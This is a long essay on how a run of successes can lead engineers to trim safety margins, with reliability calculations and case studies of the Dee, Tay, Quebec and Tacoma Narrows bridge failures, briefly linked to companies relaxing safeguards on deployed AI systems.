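# How success wears down safety margins in engineering design, and whether AI deployment follows the pattern

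## Safety margins and why success might wear them away

A safety margin is any strength, checking or restriction beyond what designers expect normal use to need. Bridges contain more steel than everyday traffic demands, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft farther apart than they would if every pilot and instrument were perfect. Margins cost money, and on most days they appear to do nothing. Several writers on engineering have argued that, for this reason, years without an accident lead the people in charge to see margins as waste. They trim a margin, and when nothing goes wrong they trim it again, until something fails. This pattern of cutting a safety margin because nothing has gone wrong so far can be called success-driven erosion.

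The engineer Henry Petroski argued over several decades that success wears down safety margins. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker had already noticed in 1977 that major bridge failures came roughly thirty years apart, and William Starbuck and Frances Milliken later built a related theory around the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. Companies that deploy AI systems may now be tempted to reduce their safety margins in the same way. They also use safeguards, such as requiring a coding agent to ask before it acts, and build up long records in which nothing terrible happened.

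### Loads, strengths and failure modes

The loads on a structure include its own weight, which engineers call the dead load, and loads that come and go, such as traffic, snow and wind. The structure's strength is the greatest load it can bear. The factor of safety is the strength divided by the load designers expect. A beam that can bear 20 tonnes and is expected to carry 10 has a factor of 2.

The factor of safety can fall even when the structure stays the same. Petroski's *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods* (2000), a chapter written for US judges, gives the example of libraries. Designers might assume that an upper floor will carry about 150 pounds per square foot of books, shelves and readers. Compact shelving, which removes most of the aisles, can raise that to 300 pounds or more. If the floor would give way at 450 pounds, a load of 300 pounds lowers the factor from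 3 to 1.5.

A failure mode is a particular way of failing. A cable can snap, a slender column can buckle, and a bridge deck can twist in the wind. Repeated loading can also grow cracks in a part that would easily survive any single load, which engineers call fatigue. Petroski's favorite example was Speak & Spell, a spelling toy of the late 1970s whose plastic keys broke in the order of how often English uses the letters, starting with E. Each mode has its own factor of safety. An airplane's designers want a much larger factor against the wings breaking off than against a dent in the fuselage. So a bridge's factor of safety covers only the failure modes that somebody thought to calculate.

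Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure that engineers want a safety factor to cover: loads higher than forecast, materials weaker than forecast, imperfect theory of a known failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, for instance in design. Engineers can often put probabilities on variation in loads and materials. Ignorance and error are harder to quantify, since a calculation can hardly correct for the chance that it is itself wrong. Some engineers half-jokingly call the safety factor a "factor of ignorance." Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis, for setting priorities, and safety factors, for dangers to which they can't assign a meaningful probability.

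The last item on Hansson's list is disputed. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* argues that human error causes by far the most structural failures and that safety factors, by their nature, do not cover it. Whether they do probably depends on the error. A factor of 2 will absorb an engineer's underestimate of a load by a fifth. It would not have absorbed the mistake behind the collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. During construction, pairs of shorter rods replaced them, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, which is enough on its own to use up a factor of 2.

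### Petroski's thesis

Petroski treats a design as a hypothesis that the structure will stand. He takes from the philosopher Karl Popper the point that a single counterexample refutes a hypothesis, while no number of confirmations proves it. When a bridge falls, engineers know that something in their analysis was wrong or missing. If it stands, the analysis may have been right, but it could also be that the worst storm has yet to come or that the steel was better than the specification. In a passage that the website Novel Investor reproduces, Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) emphasizes this kind of luck, noting that one bridge may have flawless steel, good maintenance and light traffic, while an identical bridge has none of these.

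That asymmetry does not reduce safety margins by itself. According to the thesis, designers reduce them after a design succeeds. When a design works, the *Reference Guide* says, there is "a natural tendency to pare down those designs to shed excess strength," because excess strength usually adds weight, and weight adds cost. Designers leave out parts that look superfluous or put the material under more stress. Some cheat by using less reinforcement than the drawings show. Often they build a larger version of the same design, which is riskier than it looks. Enlarging every dimension of a structure by 20% increases its weight by 73% (1.2 cubed) but increases the cross-section that carries the weight by only 44% (1.2 squared). The stress from the structure's own weight rises by 20%, and a factor of safety of 2 against that weight falls to about 1.7.

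In *Success Through Failure*, a 2006 article for a NASA magazine, Petroski asks the reader to imagine that the Titanic had missed the iceberg. Its reputation as unsinkable would have grown with every crossing. Rival companies would have copied it, then built larger and cheaper ships with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats, all sharing the original's weakness. A safety margin need not be physical. In an interview with Faith & Leadership, Petroski illustrated overconfidence with engineers who decide, during a period without collapses, that they can inspect bridges less often.

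In the final step, designers copy the features of a successful design but forget the reasons for them. *The Design Climate for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1994), a chapter of Petroski's book *Design Paradigms*, argues that some suspension bridge designers of the 1920s and 1930s did this. After almost half a century of relatively good experience, they extrapolated from bridges that had worked and forgot or ignored the principles behind them.

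The thesis has obvious gaps as a general law. The *Reference Guide* warns that if the paring down "continues indefinitely, failure is sure to occur," which is close to a tautology and gives no idea of how soon. Some designs that went far beyond experience have worked well. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, which opened in 1890, had spans about twice as long as those of any earlier bridge of its type. Petroski also grants that there are good reasons to lower a factor of safety, including better materials, theory and tools of analysis. The blog post *Factors of safety* (2025) points out that "it has worked for years" is a decent reason to keep a factor where it is, but that people also use it to justify lowering the factor. A thinner margin is therefore not evidence that success wore it down unless we know why somebody thinned it.

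### Roebling's method

Petroski's model of how to do better was John Roebling (1806–69), a German-born engineer who worked in the United States. Suspension bridges often failed in the first half of the nineteenth century. Wind destroyed their decks, and several collapsed under marching soldiers. British railway engineers concluded that suspension bridges could not carry trains. To cross a strait in Wales, Robert Stephenson instead built the Britannia Bridge from wrought-iron tubes large enough for trains to run through. The bridge was strong but expensive, and steam locomotives made the inside of the tubes filthy.

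Roebling studied the same failures to learn what he had to design against. He decided that "storms are unquestionably the greatest enemies of suspension bridges" (quoted in Petroski, 2007, *Success & Failure*). To resist them, he made the deck heavy enough to stay put in a gust, stiffened it with girders and trusses so that it kept its shape, and added diagonal cables, or stays, to restrain any movement that still occurred. Stephenson wrote to him that "if your bridge succeeds, mine is a magnificent blunder." Roebling's bridge over the Niagara Gorge opened in 1855 and carried trains.

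Roebling seems to have felt that he had to justify paying so much attention to disaster. Petroski (2004), in *Past and Future Failures*, quotes him as saying that he had discussed the weak points of suspension bridges only "to show how much caution is necessary." But this habit gave every part of the bridge a stated purpose, which anyone could have looked up before removing that part. Later designers mostly saw the Brooklyn Bridge, which Roebling designed and his son and daughter-in-law completed in 1883, as a success to improve on. They considered the stays redundant and dropped them. In time some also dropped the trusses and then reduced the weight.

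The Niagara bridge also complicates Petroski's asymmetry a little, because in this case a success refuted a claim. One working bridge was enough to disprove the claim that no suspension bridge could carry trains, though it could not show that the next suspension bridge would be safe.

### What a run of successes can establish

Popper's point is about universal statements, but engineers mostly work with rates, and a long run of successes is some evidence about a failure rate. A hypothetical example shows roughly how much.

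Suppose that the largest load a structure meets in its life averages 100 units, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Strength varies from one structure to the next as well, with a standard deviation of 10% of its average. Both follow the normal bell curve, independently of each other, and a structure fails if its load exceeds its strength. The reliability index is the gap between average strength and average load, measured in standard deviations of that gap. With average strength *R*, it is

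(*R* − 100) / √(15² + (0.1*R*)²)

At a factor of safety of 2.0, average strength is 200 and the average gap is 100. The gap's standard deviation is √(225 + 400), or 25, so the index is 100/25, or 4.0. A normally distributed quantity falls that far below its average about once in 32,000 cases.

| Factor of safety | Average gap | Standard deviation of gap | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
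| 2.0 | 100 | 25.0 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
| 1.8 | 80 | 23.4 | 3.4 | 0.03% |
| 1.6 | 60 | 21.9 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 1.4 | 40 | 20.5 | 1.9 | 2.6% |

The cuts are equal in size, but each multiplies the chance of failure by roughly ten. Suppose designers build twenty structures with a safety factor of 2.0, then twenty at 1.8, then twenty at 1.6. The chance that all sixty survive is 93%. If they do, the designers have cut the factor twice without a failure. A third cut, to 1.4, feels no different to them from the last one, but the chance that at least one of the next twenty structures fails is 40%.

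The perfect record was always weak evidence of safety. If the average failure rate were 5%, all sixty structures would survive only about one time in twenty, so their survival lets a statistician say with 95% confidence that the average rate is below about 5%. The true average was about 0.12%, some forty times lower. Sixty survivals are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.12% from 2.6%, the rate at the dangerous factor of 1.4, because sixty structures built at that factor would all survive about one time in five.

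Engineers who had measured how loads and strengths vary could have filled in the table before building anything. But they would have had to trust the bell curve far from its center, where there is little data. Hansson notes that tests on materials often cannot distinguish between distributions that agree in the middle but differ at the extremes. In this example, slightly lopsided (lognormal) curves with the same averages and spreads would raise the chance of failure by about half at a safety factor of 2.0 but by only a tenth at 1.4, so the figures are least certain for the safest designs.

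More seriously, the table covers only one failure mode, plain overload. Suppose that thinner structures are also more flexible, and that at a factor of 1.4 the wind can set them twisting. The sixty earlier structures were too stiff to twist, so their survival is no evidence about twisting, and the 2.6% does not include that risk. Galileo gave an early example of this kind of failure. Some people had stored a long marble column on two supports, one near each end, and added a third in the middle because they feared it would break there. The column broke anyway, in a way that two supports could not have caused.

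Hansson draws a practical rule from this, using the example of a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson says the naval architect should include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. This is sound advice for lifeboats but less helpful as a general rule, because it doesn't specify how large a margin is enough, and an engineer who followed it everywhere could never remove a safety measure.

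### Two routes to a thinner margin

In Petroski's account, people see that structures have stood and conclude that the safety margin must be larger than necessary. The margin can also shrink without anyone drawing a conclusion from success.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish industrial safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) describes any workplace as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, a workload that people will not accept, and the limit of acceptable performance, where accidents begin. Within these boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do a job, and they constantly try small variations. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers steadily push for lower cost, and workers look for the way that takes the least effort. Both pressures point toward the accident boundary, so the way people work drifts toward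 it instead of varying randomly.

Success can wear away safety margins by removing resistance to cutting them. Dangerous plants and ships have several defences, so when someone breaches one, nothing visible happens. A person who skips a check gets no warning, and neither does a colleague in another department who skips a different one. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The people who handled its cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking had each been trying to run their own part efficiently, and none of them could see how many of the other defences were still in place. Rasmussen argues that defences in such systems "are likely to degenerate systematically through time" when cost pressure dominates. Safety campaigns counter this only while they last. He also has little confidence in thick margins, which he expects to deteriorate under pressure.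 He would rather make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practice working near it.

The model is easier to draw than to use for measurement. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applies it to hospitals, calls it descriptive. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) finds it hard to turn into monitoring for software, partly because many of the useful signals are shares of a whole and partly because the software keeps changing. Hindsight is also a risk, because after an accident an investigator can describe almost any history as a drift toward the edge. It therefore helps to have separate evidence of the pressure and of the drift.

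The two routes leave different evidence. If people inferred safety from success, they should cite the record in their memos and speeches, and a better grasp of statistics might have stopped them. If cost or competition drove the cuts, they should follow budgets, deadlines and rivals' actions, and people may cite the record only afterward, as a justification. Better statistics would then help little, and someone would have to counter the pressure itself. Many cases will involve both, since a manager under pressure to save money has a motive to find a good record persuasive.

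### Four questions for each case

Nearly every structure that fails has stood until then, so almost any collapse can seem to show that success wore down safety margins. Four questions provide a stricter test of whether it did.

1. Was a margin cut? There has to be a before and an after, whether in a factor of safety, an inspection schedule or a restriction on use. A heavier load on the same structure counts. A design that was too weak from the start does not.

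2. Was past success the reason? The best evidence is what the people who made the decision wrote or said at the time. New measurements, better materials, cost, competition and plain miscalculation are the main rival explanations.

3. Were there warnings? These include near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm and did not. It matters how people read them, since someone can take a near miss as proof that the margin is nearly gone or as proof that it is still sufficient.

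4. Was the failure mode new? If engineers already knew the mode, a larger factor of safety against it would have helped, and the earlier successes were at least some evidence about it. If the mode was new, those successes were no evidence about it. Where nothing has failed yet, the thing to ask is whether the system can now fail in ways that it could not while it was building up its good record.

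## Three railway bridges: the Dee, the Tay and Quebec

Sibly and Walker's list of major bridge failures begins with three railway bridges, which fell in 1847, 1879 and 1907. Petroski treats all three as cases of engineers relying too much on a good record. The answers to the four questions differ from bridge to bridge.

### The Dee Bridge, 1847

British railway companies of the 1840s built many bridges from cast iron, which was cheap. Cast iron is strong when squeezed but brittle when stretched. A loaded beam sags, which squeezes its upper half and stretches its lower half, so a cast-iron beam tends to crack from the bottom. Foundries rarely cast beams longer than about 30 feet. To span wider gaps, engineers built what they called trussed girders, bolting castings end to end and adding bars, or ties, of wrought iron, which resists stretching much better.

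Robert Stephenson, the engineer of the Britannia Bridge, used trussed girders to carry a railway over the River Dee at Chester. He first planned five arches on heavy masonry piers, but the riverbed seemed too weak, so he switched to three spans of about 98 feet each. Velez (2013), in *Design Complacency*, reports that each span was nearly 10 feet longer than any earlier trussed girder.

The ties ran diagonally down from the ends of each girder to the joints between its castings. Stephenson expected them to tighten as the girder sagged and carry the tension that the cast iron could not. But ties that pull on both ends of a girder also compress it, as a bowstring compresses a bow, and because these ties pulled off-center, they bent it too. The extra compression fell on the top flange, the strip of metal along the upper edge, which was much smaller than the bottom one. Under enough compression,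 such a strip bows out sideways and the whole girder twists, which engineers call lateral torsional buckling. The deck timbers made this more likely because they rested on only one side of each girder.

James Walker and Captain John Simmons, who investigated for the government, concluded instead that the ties went slack when a train made the bridge sag, and so added no strength. On either account, Stephenson did not have the reserve of strength he was counting on. The cast iron alone had a factor of safety of about 1.5, and he had no precise way to calculate what the ties added.

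The extra 10 feet mattered more than it may seem. Lengthening a girder from 88 feet to 98, with the same cross-section and load per foot, increases the bending by about 24%, because bending grows with the square of the length. Its resistance to buckling sideways falls by at least 10%. Together, these changes raise the ratio of bending to buckling resistance by nearly 40%. Stephenson's girders were not simple enlargements of earlier ones, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.

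General Charles Pasley, the government's inspector of railways, approved the bridge in 1846. Petroski's article in American Scientist quotes James Sutherland, who has written on Stephenson's work, as saying that Pasley opposed this kind of trussing but virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge "because of the number of apparently successful ..."

There were warnings. Before the bridge opened, Stephenson replaced a cracked section of one girder, blaming a fault in the casting. Painters working under the bridge measured it sagging by 3 to 5 inches under passenger trains, though he and his staff apparently did not know it moved so much. On May 24, 1847, six trains crossed safely. Stephenson then had his men spread about 18 tons of crushed stone on the deck to protect its timbers from sparks, because another railway bridge had recently burned down, according to the National Transport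 Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester*. A girder broke under the next train, and five people died.

At the inquest Pasley criticized the ties. Stephenson answered that the train had come off the rails and struck the girder sideways, and three other leading engineers agreed with him. When Stephenson offered to alter the bridge to calm the public, the jury foreman replied that he would not travel over it, according to Grace's Guide, a history of British industry. The jury blamed the weakness of the girders but cleared Stephenson of negligence, and asked for a national inquiry into cast-iron bridges. The royal commission that followed reported two years later that cast iron generally did well under a steady load but tended to break after fewer than 900 cycles of bending.

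Engineers still disagree about the cause. Petroski thought torsional buckling was the most likely one (quoted in An Engineer's Aspect, *The Dee Railway Bridge Disaster of 1847*, 2009). Peter Lewis and a colleague at the Open University argued instead for fatigue. They loaded a plastic model of the girder and found that stress concentrated at the sharp corners of a decorative molding, where they think a crack started and grew with each train. Taylor's *Iron, Engineering and Architectural History in Crisis* refers to "continuing uncertainty" about the cause.

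If the girder buckled, the survival of shorter bridges was poor evidence that it was safe, because buckling had not been a serious danger for them. If it cracked from fatigue, every safe crossing did a little damage and reduced the bridge's safety margin, without anyone deciding to reduce it.

### The Tay Bridge, 1879

Success is a much weaker explanation for the collapse of the Tay Bridge, which Thomas Bouch built across a wide estuary at Dundee in Scotland. It was the longest bridge in the world when it opened in 1878, but only because it had so many spans. No single span went beyond what engineers had already built.

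Bouch had planned to stand nearly all of the bridge on brick piers. During construction he discovered that much of the riverbed was not solid rock (Swinfen, *The Fall of the Tay Bridge*, 2016), so for the rest of the bridge he switched to towers of cast-iron columns braced together with wrought-iron bars. Bolts fastened these bars to lugs, small projections with holes through them, cast as part of each column. The wind's sideways force on the bridge therefore passed through lugs of brittle iron.

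In a storm in December 1879, the highest and longest girders of the Tay Bridge fell into the river with a train and its 75 passengers. The court of inquiry blamed the "insufficiency of the cross bracing and its fastenings." Thomas Bouch, who designed the bridge, had allowed for barely one-fifth of the wind force that might have acted on it that night. Because wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, this meant he had planned for a wind less than half as fast. Even a safety factor of 4 on the force he assumed would not have been enough.

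The three members of the court agreed on much of this but not on whether they should assign blame. Two signed a short report. The court's president, a lawyer, wrote a longer one in which he was more willing to name individuals and called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained."

Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, reexamined the photographs and testimony from the inquiry. Painters and fitters had told the court that the piers under the high girders swayed whenever a train crossed. Lewis and Reynolds argue that this swaying loosened the structure and slowly cracked the lugs, and that the bridge was already failing when the storm came. They point to marks on the broken iron that a slowly growing crack might leave. Martin, who has published rival analyses with a colleague, finds only limited evidence of such marks. *A Conflict of Interest at the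 Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry* (2024) describes a consensus among many modern commentators that the bracing was bound to fail in a wind as strong as that night's. If so, fatigue may have hastened the collapse, but the bridge would have fallen without it.

Both accounts involve a failure mode that was already known. Engineers knew that wind pushes on bridges, and a summary of the German engineer August Wöhler's fatigue tests on railway axles had appeared in English in 1867. According to the Open University's *Mechanical tests by David Kirkaldy*, Kirkaldy tested the bridge's wrought iron while Bouch was designing it, but did not test the cast-iron lugs until after the disaster.

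The Tay therefore fails the first of the four questions. Bouch never made an adequate allowance for wind, so he had none to trim. The change from brick to iron may have reduced the margin, but he made it because of the riverbed. Poor upkeep could count as erosion if the railway neglected the bridge because it seemed to be doing well, but the president's criticism alone does not establish that. Bad design, construction and maintenance are enough to explain the collapse.

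### From the Forth Bridge to Quebec

When the Tay Bridge fell, Bouch was already building a suspension bridge over the Firth of Forth, near Edinburgh. The railway replaced him with John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, who built a massive steel cantilever bridge instead. In a cantilever bridge, an arm reaches out over the water from each main pier, and an anchor arm on the landward side holds it down. The two arms over the water may carry a shorter span between them. The lower chords, the members along the bottom edge of the arms, are under heavy compression.

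*Engineering Dreams Into Disaster*, a history of the Tay Bridge, calls the Forth Bridge "over-engineered and over-cautious." It did have a large margin, because the rules that Fowler and Baker worked under limited the stress in the steel to a quarter of its tensile strength. But it weighed considerably less per foot than the later bridge at Quebec, even though it was designed for several times as much wind, if only about half the train load. Fowler and Baker achieved this partly by using stronger steel and giving the main compression members a more solid shape, rather than just adding metal.

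Petroski argues that the success of the Forth Bridge made the cantilever the fashionable choice for long railway spans. The bridge over the St. Lawrence near Quebec was to beat the Forth's record span by almost 100 feet. The engineers copied the type of bridge but not the Forth's particular design. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908), part of its report on the collapse, explains that American bridge companies could not have made the Forth's chords without changing their shop equipment and methods. The Quebec designers used latticed chords, in which small diagonal bars tie several long plates, or ribs, together. These had worked well for about twenty-five years on much smaller bridges.

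The Quebec Bridge Company had very little money. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper of New York, had one of the best reputations in North America. The original plan had a main span of 1,600 feet. In May 1900 Cooper recommended 1,800 feet, for reasons that the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) reproduces. The piers would stand in shallower water, which would save at least a year of building and reduce the danger from ice, and the shorter schedule would make it easier to raise money. He put the extra cost at only $200,000, provided that the company changed its specifications to allow, among other things, higher stress in the steel.

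In 1903 Robert Douglas, a government bridge engineer, objected to the high stresses. His superior chose to rely on Cooper but proposed hiring an independent engineer to check the drawings. Cooper protested that this "puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." The contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company, supported him, and the government gave way. From then on, nobody with the authority to overrule Cooper checked his judgment. The commissioners thought his reputation justified this confidence in him, but also that his involvement had produced "a false feeling of security."

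### Where Quebec's factor of safety went

Cooper allowed a stress of about 21,000 pounds per square inch under ordinary loads and 24,000 in extreme conditions. The commissioners believed that his limit for ordinary loads had no precedent in bridge engineering. His limit for extreme conditions had a precedent in New York's Blackwell's Island Bridge, but engineers were still designing and building that bridge, so it had no record of success.

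Cooper set the stress limit at Quebec a third higher than it would have been under the rule for two earlier American cantilevers, the Monongahela and Thebes bridges. That rule allowed 21,000 pounds per square inch for the bridge's own weight but only half as much for trains. At Quebec, the bridge's own weight accounted for roughly two-thirds of the stress in the main members, so the older rule works out at 15,750 pounds per square inch.

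The commissioners judged it unsafe to expect the chords to bear more than 32,000 pounds per square inch. At that strength, these stresses give a factor of safety of 2.0 under the older rule and 1.5 under Cooper's, and Cooper's factor fell to 1.3 in extreme conditions. The commissioners thought that no great public structure should load a compression member to more than half its strength, which would have required a factor of at least 2.

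The longer span lowered the safety factor indirectly, through the stress limit, because Cooper's recommendation depended on permission to raise that limit. Lengthening the span by an eighth would have increased the bending by about 27% if the designers had kept the same chords, but they added steel to carry the increase.

The designers also underestimated how much the added steel would weigh. In April 1904 Peter Szlapka, Phoenix's designing engineer, expected the bridge to weigh no more than about 62.7 million pounds. The final figure was 74.1 million, 18% more. Engineers normally guess the weight, design the parts, and then recalculate. The first guess is usually good enough on ordinary bridges, and in the rush to finish the drawings nobody at Phoenix recalculated. Cooper learned of the error in early 1906, when workers had already put up part of the bridge. He estimated that the extra weight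 raised the stresses by 7 to 10%, decided this was still safe, and let the work continue.

C. C. Schneider, an engineer whom the government hired after the collapse, found that stresses would have exceeded the specified limits by 11 to 20% in the anchor arms' chords and by 24% in the worst lower chord of the cantilever arms. The commissioners concluded that the finished bridge would have had to be condemned because of the error, even if its chords had been sound.

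The chords were unsound because the latticing was too weak to make the four ribs in each one act together. The designers had used the same latticing on a chord with 781 square inches of steel as on one with 301. When Szlapka later reconstructed the calculation he had made on the day of the collapse, he used a stress of 18,000 pounds per square inch in the chord that gave way. If that figure is about right, the chord had little more than half the strength that the commissioners thought an engineer might expect.

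| Stage | Stress under ordinary loads (lb per sq in) | Strength of chord (lb per sq in) | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monongahela and Thebes rule | 15,750 | 32,000 | 2.0 |
| Cooper's higher limit | 21,000 | 32,000 | 1.5 |
| With 10% more stress from the bridge's own weight | 23,100 | 32,000 | 1.4 |
| With the latticing as built | 23,100 | 18,000 | 0.8 |

Cooper's higher limit reduced the factor of safety by about a quarter, and the error in weight reduced what was left by 9%. The weak latticing then cut the remainder by 44%, which was enough to make the bridge collapse before it carried any trains.

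The older stress limit would have required a third more steel in the chords, but it might not have saved the Quebec Bridge. In Szlapka's formula, the force on the latticing depends on the total load and how far the chord has bent, not on the chord's thickness, so thicker chords with the same latticing might have failed at about the same load.

Engineers had long known that compression members buckle, but the commissioners found no generally accepted formula for how strong the latticing on such large ones needed to be. Schneider disagreed, claiming that engineers could calculate the forces accurately enough. Phoenix had a testing machine and could have checked its theory before construction. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* notes that money for tests was hard to find.

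### The bent chords

Problems in the chords were visible several weeks before the bridge collapsed. In June 1907 Norman McLure, who inspected the construction work for the Quebec company, reported that ribs did not line up at four joints. Cooper told him to do the best he could and added, "It is not serious." In August McLure found a worse misalignment and became convinced that the ribs had bent after the chords came under load. Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, thought that they had been bent in the workshop. Cooper suspected that a beam had hit them. They argued by letter for almost three weeks while construction continued to add weight to the bridge.

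On August 27 inspectors measured another chord, close to the main pier, and found that its bend had grown by more than an inch in about a week. The foreman said he would stop work but changed his mind overnight, and Edward Hoare, the Quebec company's chief engineer, let him carry on. Hoare wrote to Cooper that a halt would hurt morale and that they might lose their workers for the rest of the season. Phoenix's engineer on site, A. H. Birks, tried to persuade everyone that the chord had always been bent. Birks knew how carefully the designers had worked and could calculate that the stress was still far below the planned maximum.

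McLure took the measurements to New York. Cooper saw them on August 29 and telegraphed Phoenix to add no more load, wrongly believing that work had already stopped. Deans read the telegram at about three o'clock and waited for McLure to arrive. They had just agreed to leave the matter until morning when the bridge fell, killing 75 of the 86 men at work. The commissioners believed that nobody could have saved the bridge after August 27, but that better judgment might have saved the men.

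### Which bridge fits the thesis best

Quebec is the clearest case of a reduced safety margin, because Cooper deliberately raised the stresses beyond earlier practice. It is harder to show that he did so because of past success, and the best evidence is a remark by the commissioners about the profession as a whole. Older engineers had allowed less stress in compression than in tension, but younger ones allowed the same in both, with "complete success." The commissioners suspected that this had worked only because engineers had rarely stressed the steel to much more than half its elastic limit, the point beyond which it does not return to its original shape. Their suspicion is very close to Petroski's account of how designers misread a good record.

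But Cooper mostly gave other reasons. He thought he could predict the real loads better than the original specifications did, and he wanted to save the company money. The commissioners denied that a desire to economize had caused the fatal errors, and Phoenix, which charged by the pound, had no reason to skimp on steel. However, the commissioners also wrote that Cooper constantly felt the need to avoid adding to the company's costs. Past success did more to weaken the checks on Cooper. The government gave up an independent review because of his record, and Birks explained away a bent chord partly because he trusted the designers.

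Brady, an engineer who investigates structural failures, summarizes Sibly and Walker's view that these bridges were as strong as accepted methods required but behaved in a new way, because something unimportant in small bridges became critical in large ones. This explanation fits the Dee well if its girders buckled. It only partly fits Quebec, where the latticing did become critical with size but the bridge also failed to meet its own specifications.

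Of the three bridges, the Dee fits the pattern best. Engineers had stretched a familiar design, at least one warning had a convenient explanation, and the failure mode was probably new. Most importantly, Pasley, one of the people responsible for the bridge's safety, came close to saying that earlier successes had persuaded him to approve it. The case is weaker because Pasley did not choose the design, and because, without the safety factors of earlier trussed girders, nobody can say how much margin Stephenson gave up.

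Problems with the foundations, rather than past success, prompted the most important design changes at all three bridges. Stephenson chose longer spans because he doubted that the riverbed would support heavy piers. Bouch found less rock than he expected and replaced brick with iron in the piers. Cooper lengthened the span at Quebec partly to keep the piers out of deep water. A good record may still have made these changes feel safer than they were.

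## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the slimming of suspension bridges

After the Quebec collapse, engineers stopped preferring cantilevers for the longest spans, as American Scientist notes, and suspension bridges took their place. Over the next three decades, American designers made suspension bridges much longer and gave up most of the stays, trusses and weight that Roebling had used to keep a deck steady in the wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State took this furthest. It opened in July 1940 and fell four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, killing a dog trapped in a car but no people.

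### How the decks became slimmer

The Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 had a main span of 1,595 feet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Top All-Time Bridges*. It had both stays and stiffening trusses. A stiffening truss, a framework of steel triangles along the edge of the roadway, spreads a truck's weight over many of the cables that hold up the deck. The Williamsburg Bridge, which opened nearby in 1903, had trusses 40 feet deep, about a fortieth of the bridge's span. Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn't Collapse* describes the bridge as ugly but very steady.

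Four bridges of the 1930s had much less stiffening for their size. Most of these figures come from *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, a set of pages by the Washington State Department of Transportation.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (ft) | Width (ft) | Deck depth (ft) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth | Deck weight (lb per ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | 106 | 10 | 33 | 350 | 31,590 |
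| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 25 | 47 | 168 | — |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 11 | 31 | 209 | — |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 72 | 350 | 5,700 |

Designers trimmed the dimensions of suspension bridges unevenly from one bridge to the next. Othmar Ammann made the deck of the George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, 1/350 as deep as its span, when 1/60 had been standard for shorter bridges. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* explains that this worked because the bridge was so long and heavy. The Golden Gate Bridge still had trusses. On the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, Ammann used plate girders, which are solid walls of steel, instead of trusses, but the deck was still wide for its length.

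Tacoma had the George Washington's shallow proportions without its width or weight. It was lighter partly because it had two lanes and the George Washington had eight, but even per square foot of deck, Tacoma weighed only about half as much.

### Deflection theory

These designs were based on a respected theory, which Griggs (2022), in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, traces to the Austrian engineer Josef Melan. Leon Moisseiff, then an engineer for the City of New York, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. He later advised on the George Washington, Golden Gate and Bronx-Whitestone bridges.

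Older methods of calculation treated the main cables as if they kept the same shape under traffic, so the trusses had to resist all the bending. In reality, a truck pulls the cables slightly out of shape, and their tension resists the change. Deflection theory takes this into account. Most of the tension comes from the bridge's own weight. If the deck and cables weigh *w* per foot, the span is *L* and the cables sag by *f* in the middle, their horizontal pull is about

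*wL*² / 8*f*

A long, heavy bridge with flat cables therefore needs less help from trusses. This led Moisseiff to stiffen an earlier design for the Tacoma bridge by lengthening its main span from 2,600 to 2,800 feet and reducing the sag from 260 to 232 feet. By the formula, these changes give 30% more pull for each pound of weight per foot. However, he also made the deck lighter, which reduces the pull.

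The theory was sound for its purpose, and engineers still use it. But it gives only a bridge's resting position under a steady load. Designers treated wind as a steady sideways push and did not calculate whether a small movement of the deck would die away or grow.

Engineers had originally used the trusses to limit motion in the wind as well as to carry traffic. Buonopane and Billington's *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (1993) identifies wind-driven motion in nineteenth-century bridges as one of the main reasons engineers adopted them. Deflection theory showed that a heavy bridge could carry traffic without deep trusses, but not that it could do without them in the wind.

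### A cheaper bridge for Tacoma

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, drew the first official design for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. It had trusses 25 feet deep and would have cost $11 million. The state asked a federal agency, the Public Works Administration, to help pay for it. Moisseiff told the agency that he could cut the cost to $7 million, and the state hired him. Eldridge later wrote that Moisseiff and a partner firm had gone to Washington, D.C., to win the commission. The agency's head denied having favored any firm. Griggs thinks Eldridge's version is probably closer to the truth.

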